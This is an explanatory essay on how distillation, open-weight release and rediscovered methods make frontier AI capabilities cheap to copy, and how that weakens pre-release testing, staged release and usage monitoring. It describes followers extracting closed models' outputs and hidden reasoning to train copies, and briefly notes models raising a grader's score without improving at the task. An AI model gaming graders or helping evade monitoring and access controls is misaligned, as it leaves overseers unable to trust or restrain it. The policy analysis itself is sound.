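# How cheaper replication of frontier AI models weakens safety measures that assume few developers

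## What is being replicated, and which safety measures assume few developers?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. Most belong to Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini series. Developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can spend. Matching a capability that a frontier model already has is cheaper. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research institute RAND, describes how better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of know-how tend to lower the cost once somebody has shown that a capability is possible. A later model that reaches the same capability, by whatever route, is a replica, and its developer is a follower.

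Cheap replication gives more people useful tools and reduces dependence on a handful of firms. It also weakens safety policy, because companies and governments designed many of their safety measures when a few well-known firms held all of the most capable models.

### How developers make a model, and who holds it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine the text it produces in response to the text it receives. Developers set these numbers in two stages. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjust the weights when its predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to respond in a particular way. In post-training, they refine the base model, partly by fine-tuning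 it on smaller, selected sets of examples and partly by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The model learns to follow instructions, work through problems in steps, and refuse certain requests, and these refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned.

How much control a developer keeps over a model depends on what happens to the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes closed models, whose parameters are private and which users reach only through interfaces the developer controls, from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) classes Claude and GPT as closed and lists DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM among the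 open-weight families. Lambert reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers also publish the training data and code. This distinction hardly matters for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model. Some open-weight licences forbid certain uses, but courts have tested few of the terms.

A developer of a closed model can add protections outside the weights. It can filter requests and answers on its own servers, close an abusive customer's account, patch a weakness the day after someone finds it, or take the model down. Once it publishes the weights, it loses all of these options for that model. A company can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can reverse the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. Concordia AI, a safety and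 governance organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models, so the point comes from people who favour open release.

### Three things a follower may reproduce

People who say that a cheap new model "matches" a frontier model may mean that it gets similar benchmark scores, behaves similarly on ordinary tasks, or shares a specific dangerous capability. The new model can match the frontier model in any one of these ways without matching it in the others.

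Benchmark scores, which come from a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, are the easiest to compare and so the most often quoted. Followers are close on these scores. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 closed models held the top four places on one widely used general index and open-weight models held the next four, with the best open-weight model three points behind the leader. A three-point gap is harder to interpret. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes a model's performance, meaning a hard metric such as its error on test data, from its capabilities, meaning the problems it can solve in the world. Performance rises smoothly with investment, but capabilities may arrive abruptly and are harder to quantify. Some benchmarks measure performance and others measure capabilities.

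A follower can also tune a model to the tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* (July 2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored exceptionally well on the usual benchmarks but had a brittleness that suggested "benchmaxxing", or tuning for the test at the expense of general ability. This was his impression of a competitor's model, and he offered no measurement.

Users notice how a model behaves on ordinary tasks, but they don't always judge that behaviour well. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens (word fragments) of ChatGPT conversations. This was an early use of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Crowd workers who compared answers blind rated about 70% of the imitators' outputs as equal to ChatGPT's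 or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the imitators did no better than the base models, and sometimes worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy.

In a less well-known part of the same experiment, the researchers instead trained the imitator on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs, all of one factual type. Its accuracy on that type of question rose steeply and came near ChatGPT's, so it could copy one narrow skill even though broad imitation had failed. That failure was observed in small models in 2023, and followers now start from far stronger base models. The difference between narrow and broad imitation matters because danger tends to lie in narrow skills.

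A dangerous capability here means an ability to give substantial help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. Kimi K3 shows that a model's dangerous capabilities can differ widely from its general scores. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model in July 2026, days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. One of their tests, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. Each task is scored in stages, from reproducing a crash to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run their own commands on the target. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most cyber-capable models reached the final stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not reach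 it on any. When the earlier stages are also counted, the leading American models score 76.2% and Kimi K3 scores 32.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The institutes' other test gave a less clear result. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulation has no active defenders and deliberately includes a way in. The institutes call their results preliminary. They ran the closed models with the provider's safeguards switched off, so the test compares the models' full capabilities rather than what a customer could get from them.

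This last kind of replication matters most for safety, because an attacker needs the particular ability that the attack calls for and gains little from a model's scores in law or chemistry. A general index can therefore mislead in both directions. It made Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was at writing exploits. It could also make a model look harmless when a follower had trained it hard on one hazardous skill, if such skills are as easy to copy as factual question answering was for Gudibande and colleagues, whose experiment did not test hazardous skills. AISI also warns against drawing any inference from its cyber tests to other capabilities. Whether anyone has replicated the frontier therefore needs a separate answer for each capability that could do serious harm.

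### The few-developer assumption

Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in models from the developers that spend the most on computing power, because such capabilities probably require high performance. They expect these capabilities to spread as training gets cheaper. They conclude that overseeing those few developers addresses the most severe risks, "at least for a time". Much AI safety policy follows the same reasoning, usually without that qualification.

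The few-developer assumption is that only a small number of identifiable organisations can build or offer a given capability. It concerns a fixed level of ability, such as being able to write a working exploit for a current browser. The frontier is different because it keeps moving, so there may always be only a few developers there. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between rules tied to an absolute level of capability and rules tied to a model's standing relative to others.

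Clark writes that "Most notions of AI policy and AI safety rest on control", meaning that a small number of actors run proprietary models and that one can intervene with them at the level of the platform as well as the model. Clark's examples are classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers, and know-your-customer gates, which require users to show who they are. "Most" is a newsletter writer's estimate and nobody has counted, but people with different commitments support the claim. Tse and colleagues reviewed an earlier risk framework that Concordia AI had written with Shanghai AI Lab and found that many of its protocols presuppose a developer who can restrict access, watch usage or reverse a release. Bernardi and colleagues note that the focus on developers is typical of policy for the most advanced AI systems, while policy for weaker systems relies largely on adaptation,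 such as anti-phishing training or laws against election interference.

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a dissertation, traces the assumption that there will be few developers to what it calls the "Big Compute" paradigm. If capability comes from enormous amounts of computation, then only rich organisations can build the strongest models, their data centres are hard to hide, and the amount of computation gives regulators advance notice of what a model might do. Each inference was well founded when policymakers made it. Together they support four distinct claims, and a safety measure may depend on only some of them.

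**The developers are known.** A regulator or testing institute can list the organisations that have the capability, ideally before they release anything. Compute thresholds are meant to identify these organisations. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26.

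**Someone can persuade or compel them.** So far, developers have mostly been persuaded. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each adopted a framework under which certain capability levels trigger stronger security and tighter controls on deployment. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed going further. According to Clark's summary of the plan, frontier companies would voluntarily give their models to a US standards body up to 30 days before release, and the arrangement would become formal once it had been shown to work. These measures all assume that developers are companies with reputations, offices and something to lose.

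**Users must go through a few developers.** Anyone who wants the capability has to send requests to a developer's servers, or a partner's, where somebody can look at them. Most commercial use does go through a few providers. *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), a World Economic Forum article by Hrant Kostanyan of the AI company Reflection, puts three providers' share of American enterprises' production use of AI interfaces at roughly 88%. The article argues for open-weight AI and presents this concentration as a danger. But the figure covers businesses that buy access, who are not the users safeguards exist to stop.

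**Withholding a model keeps its capabilities out of general reach long enough for others to prepare.** AISI describes this interval as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities circulate without safeguards. It put the interval for cyber skills at four to seven months in mid-2026. Sytsma similarly concludes that export controls and rules on cloud access provide a limited period of delay by raising the cost of acquiring a capability.

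One of these claims can be true of a model while another is false. It was public knowledge that Moonshot had built Kimi K3, and two governments' institutes tested the model before Moonshot published the weights. But once the weights were out, people could use the model without going through Moonshot.

### Three measures and what they rely on

Pre-release tests, staged release and usage monitoring act early in the chain of events that leads to harm. Bernardi and colleagues divide that chain into the development of a capability, its diffusion to users, a harmful use, the initial harm and the wider impact. They class staged release and the enforcement of terms of service as diffusion interventions, which change who can use a system and how much access they have.

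A pre-release test for dangerous capabilities measures what a model could do for someone with bad intentions. Testers usually want its safeguards off, so that refusals do not hide what it can do, and they compare the result with a threshold set beforehand. The test protects people only if the developer acts on a bad result, which might mean strengthening the safeguards, narrowing access or holding the model back.

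In a staged release, the developer first gives a model to selected users, then widens access in steps. The early users might be security teams, who can use the model to fix their own systems before attackers have anything comparable. The developer can also watch for problems while the group is small and stop before the next step.

Usage monitoring starts once a provider offers a model. The provider inspects requests and accounts, often with classifiers that flag suspicious patterns, and then blocks answers, bans customers or adjusts its safeguards. This works only if the requests go to machines that the provider runs.

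| Measure | Developers are known | Someone can persuade or compel them | Users must go through them | Withholding holds for a while |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release tests | Yes: testers need to know whose model to examine, and when | Yes: the developer must hand the model over and act on the result | In part: only if the remedy is a safeguard that the provider runs | In part: only if the remedy is to delay or restrict release |
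| Staged release | In part: planning the steps requires knowing who else is close | Yes: every developer at that level must agree to go slowly | Yes: access has to pass through a gate | Yes: the purpose is to gain time |
| Usage monitoring | In part: a provider can watch its own traffic, but covering all traffic requires a full list of providers | Yes: the provider must pay for monitoring and turn customers away | Yes: a provider sees only what reaches its servers | Little: the model is already on offer |

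## How does a cheaper model acquire a frontier model's behaviour?

Staged release and usage monitoring can hinder only followers who need to query somebody else's model. Followers can replicate a model in several ways, which they usually combine. Some methods require the stronger model's internal probabilities, some require only its written answers or its published weights, and one requires little more than knowing that somebody has already succeeded.

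### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way for companies to shrink their own models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes work at Google on image and speech recognition, where the most accurate systems were too expensive to run for large numbers of users. The researchers trained a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher.

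A network that sorts images gives each possible class a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising T flattens the distribution. If three classes have logits of 10, 5 and 2, their probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.03% at a temperature of 1, and 64%, 23% and 13% at a temperature of 5. The order stays the same, but the unlikely classes have more influence on training. Their probabilities show how the teacher generalises, which a plain label does not. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

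The student's training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, has two parts. *KDExplainer* (2021), a later paper on distillation, writes them as one equation. With a correction that Hinton and colleagues recommend, it reads:

L = α · CE(y, s) + (1 − α) · T² · KL(t′ ‖ s′)

The first part compares s, the student's probabilities at a temperature of 1, with the correct label y. CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives to the correct label. The second part compares the teacher's probabilities t′ with the student's s′, both at the raised temperature T. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, equals Σ t′ᵢ log(t′ᵢ / s′ᵢ), which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. The number α sets the balance between the two parts, and a low weight on the correct labels generally worked best. The factor T² is the correction that keeps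 a higher temperature from shrinking the second part's influence on training.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The small network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the large one's output probabilities at a temperature of 20. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits. After they adjusted a single number in the small network, which they tuned on the test set, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

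The same loss works for a language model, which gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary each time it picks the next one. But the follower must be able to read those probabilities, and Gudibande and colleagues point out that customers of a closed model cannot see them, even though they can send it any input. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry safety body, likewise describes unauthorised copyists as having only the teacher's outputs to work from. Only developers who distil their own models, and anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher, can therefore use the full method. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in her 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google makes its small Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

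### Training on sampled text

An outsider can still collect what a closed model writes and fine-tune another model on it. Toner describes this as a common use of distillation today. The loss is then simpler:

L = −Σₖ log s(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₖ is the k-th token of the teacher's answer, and s is the probability that the student gives to that token. The follower sees only the token the teacher picked at each position, not the probabilities it gave to other tokens. Over many samples, this loss averages out to the KL divergence at temperature 1, plus a constant, so training on sampled text moves the student towards the same target but takes more data.

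By 2023 several projects had fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported near parity. Vicuna's developers said their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues tested such claims. They assembled a broad training set from about 50,000 conversations that users had posted online, 27,000 answers in a public research collection and 10,000 chatbot exchanges on Discord servers, so they did not have to query ChatGPT for it. The models trained on this set impressed crowd workers but did not improve on benchmarks. On a test of factual questions, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. The same model scored 27 when trained only on questions of that type.

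Measures of style changed much more. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untrained model also did so 13% of the time and the imitator 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time, so the imitator had almost no room to improve on this measure.

Imitation models probably pick up style more easily than facts because style recurs in every example, while any given fact appears rarely. The imitation data was roughly a thousandth the size of a model's pre-training data. Gudibande and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on this scale mostly teaches a model to draw on knowledge it already has, and that training it to assert facts it lacks teaches it to guess. Switching to a larger base model raised scores far more than adding imitation data did. Imitation was therefore a "false promise" when the gap between base models was wide, but a developer whose base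 model was already as good could easily copy the rest of the frontier model's behaviour.

### What reasoning traces changed

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published an open-weight reasoning model, R1, together with six smaller models trained on its working. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they made the training set. They had a version of R1 answer each question several times, kept only the correct answers, and threw out working that was hard to read. This gave about 600,000 worked solutions, to which they added some 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks. To make the six smaller models, they fine-tuned existing open-weight models on this data for two or three passes, with no further training.

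The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong school students, MATH-500 is a broader set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of doctoral-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 671 billion, 37 billion active per token | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
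| R1 student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1 student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Same base as the 32-billion student, trained by trial and error instead | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Undisclosed | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter model that learned by trial and error is a much better comparison for the student than GPT-4o, which didn't reason at length. It had the same starting point as the student and trained for more than 10,000 steps, but scored almost 26 points lower on AIME. For a model of that size, copying a stronger model's working was more effective than learning to reason by trial and error, which Guo and colleagues note took enormous computing power.

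The traces may not explain all of these results. They show the teacher trying a method, checking it, finding a mistake and starting again, which ChatGPT conversations mostly lacked, and a student can copy that procedure and use it on new problems. But DeepSeek also used nearly thirty times as much text as the largest 2023 imitation set, filtered out wrong answers, and started from much stronger base models. The published comparison doesn't separate these effects. The two smallest students in the table started from bases already specialised in mathematics, which inflates their scores on the first two tests. The base mattered in other ways too, since a 70-billion-parameter student built on Meta's Llama scored slightly below the 32-billion one on AIME.

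Companies that sell reasoning models typically hide the full reasoning from users, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and developers who want to copy the models try to extract it. A developer who gets only the final answers is closer to the position of the 2023 imitators, but starts with a far better base model.

### Graders, and trial and error

A follower can also use a frontier model as a grader. The follower's own model drafts several answers, the frontier model scores them, and the follower trains on the best answers or uses the scores as a reward. This is most useful for tasks such as writing, where no simple program can mark the result. DeepSeek used its own earlier model, V3, to check answers against reference solutions and to compare pairs of responses, judging each pair four times with the order shuffled. The Frontier Model Forum lists grading among the ways outsiders exploit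 closed models, because a grader's explanations reveal how it identifies errors and assesses quality.

A model can learn to raise its score from a grader without getting better at the task. Guo and colleagues found that longer training against a helpfulness score raised the score while results on programming contests got worse. In the final stage of R1's training, they used such scores for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

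Where a program can check the answer, the follower needs no teacher. In reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used, the model writes 16 answers to a question, and each receives a reward rᵢ for being correct and properly formatted. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek applied this training to V3's base model without first showing it any worked examples, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, gave answers that were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek started R1's training with a few thousand readable examples.

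If all 16 attempts at a question fail in the same way, every reward equals the mean, the numerator in the formula is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. Imitation can improve a weak model until some of its attempts succeed, and reinforcement learning can then improve it further. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning on general models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gain on AIME, although a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did improve. A model that learns from its own checked attempts can also become much better than its teacher, which imitation alone doesn't allow. Guo and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning on the six students, but expected that it would raise their scores substantially.

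### Open weights and rediscovered methods

All six students began as open-weight models, so DeepSeek did not have to pre-train any of them. Anyone can likewise start from published weights and train them further on whatever material they have, whether another model's text, examples written by people, or problems with checkable answers. The resulting model inherits the base model's knowledge and its gaps.

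Rediscovery requires neither the frontier model's weights nor its outputs. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, from a high-level description that left out the details of training. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about half the training compute.

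Reasoning models spread in a similar way. Several developers had their own within months of o1, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is a guess. R1-Zero is the best evidence that a follower can develop reasoning without copying it. However, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3, its base model, included many answers written by OpenAI's models, which they say they did not add on purpose.

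A training method also contains much less information than a model. Toner observes that a valuable training secret may fit into a sentence or two, and that researchers often take such secrets with them when they move between companies. DeepSeek published its recipe, so later developers didn't have to find it themselves. They still have to run experiments to make it work on their own data and chips. Epoch AI notes that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs.

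### Where imitation falls short

Small students lose breadth first. The 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, but it scored only 33.8% on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test on which GPT-4o scored 49.9% and guessing would score 25%. It did about half as well as GPT-4o on a programming test. A problem-solving method takes up less room in a model than a large stock of facts, and OpenAI's "mini" models are also weak at tasks that depend on recall. Epoch AI would be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

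A model trained by imitation can also do better on benchmarks than on the work they are meant to represent. A developer copying a frontier model collects text that is easy to check, and popular benchmarks use the same kind of problem. Mathematics and code made up three quarters of DeepSeek's training examples for its student models, and its published results for those models cover only mathematics, science and programming. DeepSeek screened its training data for overlap with the test questions. R1 itself also did well on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics exam set after its training, solving 75% of the problems, but the paper reports no such check for the students.

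Long agentic work, in which a model repeatedly takes an action, looks at the result and decides what to do next, perhaps hundreds of times, is harder still to copy. A student trained on a teacher's successful runs sees few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each step, it will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Epoch AI, following Nathan Lambert, argues that a developer trying to catch up has to build practice environments and train its own model in them by large-scale trial and error. DeepSeek had trouble doing this for software tasks in 2025, because they took so long to evaluate that it did little reinforcement learning on them. Its R1 model solved 49% of the problems on one software engineering test, up from 42% for V3, but doubled V3's score on AIME, a maths competition. A network intrusion like AISI's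 32-step simulation is also a long task, so training on text copied from a frontier model is unlikely to be enough on its own to teach a model to carry one out.

### How much compute does distillation save?

Epoch AI asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up with them. It concludes that distillation could cut the compute needed to approach broad frontier capability severalfold, though probably less than tenfold, and could cut it by much more for a narrow skill. It calls the evidence patchy.

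The models distilled from R1 are part of that evidence. They needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models to reach a given GPQA score, and orders of magnitude less to reach a given MATH score, so the estimated saving depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI also looks at broader comparisons. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. That sixfold saving is an upper bound on the effect of distillation, since other improvements contributed. The speed of OpenAI's mini models suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than their teachers, and people who compared GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time.

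None of this evidence measures compute directly. Using fewer tokens and fewer parameters each saves some compute, but the savings don't convert neatly into a single figure, and the size of the mini models is inferred from their speed. Some of the evidence also relies on human preference, the measure that made the 2023 imitators look as good as ChatGPT. Epoch AI weakens its own case by mistakenly saying that the R1 students matched their teacher's probabilities. Guo and colleagues trained them on text alone, so the result is more relevant to outsiders than the essay suggests, provided that they can get the full reasoning. "Several-fold" is a reasonable guess for a follower with a strong base model and its own reinforcement learning, but nobody has yet run the controlled comparison that would narrow it.

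### What the training text costs

The price of the text itself is easier to calculate. DeepSeek's set contained 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.31 billion tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so a set of the same size would cost 4,310 × $40, or about $172,000, plus a little for the prompts. If a follower discards three wrong answers for every one it keeps, and the wrong answers are equally long, the cost rises to about $690,000.

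Pre-training takes far more data and computation than distillation. DeepSeek trained V3's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 3,400 times as many as the distillation set contains. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Three passes over the distillation set with a 32-billion-parameter student would then take about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/1,300 of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3's pre-training. A follower could not sensibly replace pre-training with purchased output, because 14.8 trillion tokens at Anthropic's price would cost $592 million. Distillation is therefore cheap only if somebody has already paid to train the base model.

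Anthropic diverts many queries about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, so a developer trying to copy those skills may get weaker training text. An open-weight teacher model has no such filter unless whoever runs it adds one, and it is much cheaper to use. DeepSeek generated its training set with about 5,000 GPU-hours, which it values at $10,000.

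## What does replication cost, and how fast is the cost falling?

Replication cost is what a follower must spend to reach a fixed level of capability at a given date. Developers' published figures range from under $30 to more than $5 million, partly because they reproduced different things and counted different expenses. Most counted little beyond the cost of renting chips for one successful training run.

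### Published replications

In March 2023, soon after Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA models with researchers, two university projects fine-tuned them on text from OpenAI's models, an approach that later projects followed. A Stanford group built Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on 52,000 examples from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The examples cost less than $500 and the fine-tuning less than $100. Vicuna's developers spent about $300 training a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Both teams reported that their models nearly matched the OpenAI models they imitated. Gudibande and colleagues later attributed such results largely to imitation of style.

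DeepSeek's figures are larger because it trained its own base model. It reported in December 2024 that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), which it priced at $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million. Turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 took another 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000.

OpenAI's o1 also prompted several much cheaper projects. In *Sky-T1*, Berkeley's NovaSky team fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 examples, mostly worked solutions from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ. Training took 19 hours on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips and cost about $450. Another Berkeley project, TinyZero, repeated DeepSeek's trial-and-error training on a 3-billion-parameter model for under $30, but only for a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model as NovaSky on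 just 1,000 worked solutions from Google's Gemini. Their final training run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s.

The best-documented case of replication for 2026 is Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project, which publishes the code and timings for training a model as good as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2.

| Date | Replica and its target | Starting point | Stated cost | Not counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
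| March 2023 | Alpaca; text-davinci-003 | LLaMA 7B, 52,000 purchased examples | Under $600 | LLaMA, the teacher, staff | Its developers preferred it 90 times and the teacher 89 times in blind comparisons |
| March 2023 | Vicuna; ChatGPT | LLaMA 13B, 70,000 posted conversations | About $300 | LLaMA, the conversations, staff | About 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with GPT-4 as judge |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3; the leading closed models | Nothing; 14.8 trillion tokens | $5.576 million | Earlier research and trial runs, data, staff | Close to its targets on many benchmarks |
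| January 2025 | Sky-T1; o1-preview | Qwen2.5 32B, 17,000 examples | About $450 | Qwen, the teacher, unsuccessful runs, staff | AIME 43.3% against 40.0%; GPQA 56.8% against 75.2% |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1; o1 | V3, mainly trial and error | $294,000 | V3, earlier experiments, staff | AIME 79.8% against 74.4%; GPQA 71.5% against 77.3% |
| January 2025 | TinyZero; R1-Zero | Qwen2.5 3B, one number game | Under $30 | Qwen, trial runs, staff | Learned to check and revise its answers in that game |
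| January 2025 | s1; o1-preview | Qwen2.5 32B, 1,000 examples | 7 GPU-hours | Qwen, the teacher, data selection, other runs, staff | AIME 56.7% against 44.6%; GPQA 59.6% against 73.3% |
| January 2026 | nanochat; GPT-2 | Nothing; public web text | $73 | Experiments, staff | Slightly above GPT-2 on a set of 22 benchmarks |

The comparisons with o1-preview are less favourable than they look. The AIME has 30 problems, so Sky-T1's 43.3% means it solved 13, and NovaSky's figure for o1-preview corresponds to 12. Muennighoff and colleagues use OpenAI's score for o1-preview, 44.6%, which is higher than Sky-T1's. On GPQA, the doctoral-level science test, both replicas scored far below o1-preview. They reproduced its skill in competition mathematics, and Sky-T1 also reproduced much of its programming skill, but neither matched its knowledge of science.

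### What the headline figures leave out

DeepSeek stated that its $5.576 million excluded earlier research and trial runs, but many people who repeated the figure left this out. Sky-T1's $450 covers only the last of several training runs. NovaSky first tried models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, which improved only modestly and often produced repetitive text. It then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, which scored 43.3% on the AIME, and another on mathematics and code, which scored 36.7%. The score recovered only after the team added harder problems of both kinds.

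Headlines about the s1 project can omit much of the work that its paper describes in detail. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini answer all of them. After removing faulty entries, they had two Qwen models attempt the remaining questions, about 51,600, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mark the attempts. They discarded every question that either model solved, then sampled from 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long solutions. They also trained comparison models on other selections of 1,000 examples and on the full set.

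The paper gives GPU-hours but no prices, so the table below uses the rate NovaSky paid, about $3 per H100-hour. It uses DeepSeek's average of 5,355 tokens per worked solution as an estimate of the length of Gemini's answers. It prices those answers at $4 to $40 per million tokens, where $40 is the current price of Claude Fable 5.2.

| Part of the s1 project | Basis of the estimate | Approximate cost |
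|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 7 GPU-hours | $21 |
| Training on the full set for comparison | 394 GPU-hours | $1,180 |
| Three other 1,000-example runs | 7 GPU-hours each | $63 |
| Gemini's answers | 316 million tokens | $1,260–12,600 |
| Marking by Claude | 103,000 attempts, 1,000 tokens read and 100 written for each, at 2025 prices | $460 |
| Staff | One researcher for three months at $100,000 a year | $25,000 |
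| Pre-training the Qwen model | 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations at DeepSeek's cost per operation | $5.6 million |
| Developing Gemini | Google has published no figure | Unknown |

Excluding staff and the Qwen model, the project costs about $3,000 to $14,400, roughly 140 to 690 times the cost of the final run. Adding one researcher raises the total to between $28,000 and $39,000. The Qwen estimate uses Alibaba's statement that it trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, and assumes that Alibaba was as efficient as DeepSeek.

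The omitted costs are real, but most of them only have to be paid once, so the right total depends on who is replicating the model. A country or company that wanted the same capability without relying on anyone else would have to spend millions. Muennighoff and colleagues didn't, because Alibaba had already paid for Qwen and given the weights away. They then published their own data, code and weights, so the next developer could skip the selection work too and train the same model, s1, for about $21, or download it for free.

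Experiments are the exception, since every developer who wants to go beyond a published recipe has to run more. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI, had two AI agents try to beat the record in a public contest to train a small language model in the fewest steps. The agents made about 10,000 runs, used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. At $3 per chip-hour, that 2% reduction cost about $42,000.

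### GPT-2 from 2019 to 2026

GPT-2 gives the longest price series for one fixed target. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained the largest version on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. Karpathy's run in January 2026 took 3.04 hours on eight H100s, which together rent for about $24 an hour, and cost $73. The price fell by a factor of about 590 in seven years, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Outsiders had already recreated the model in 2019, as OpenGPT-2, during the dispute over its staged release.

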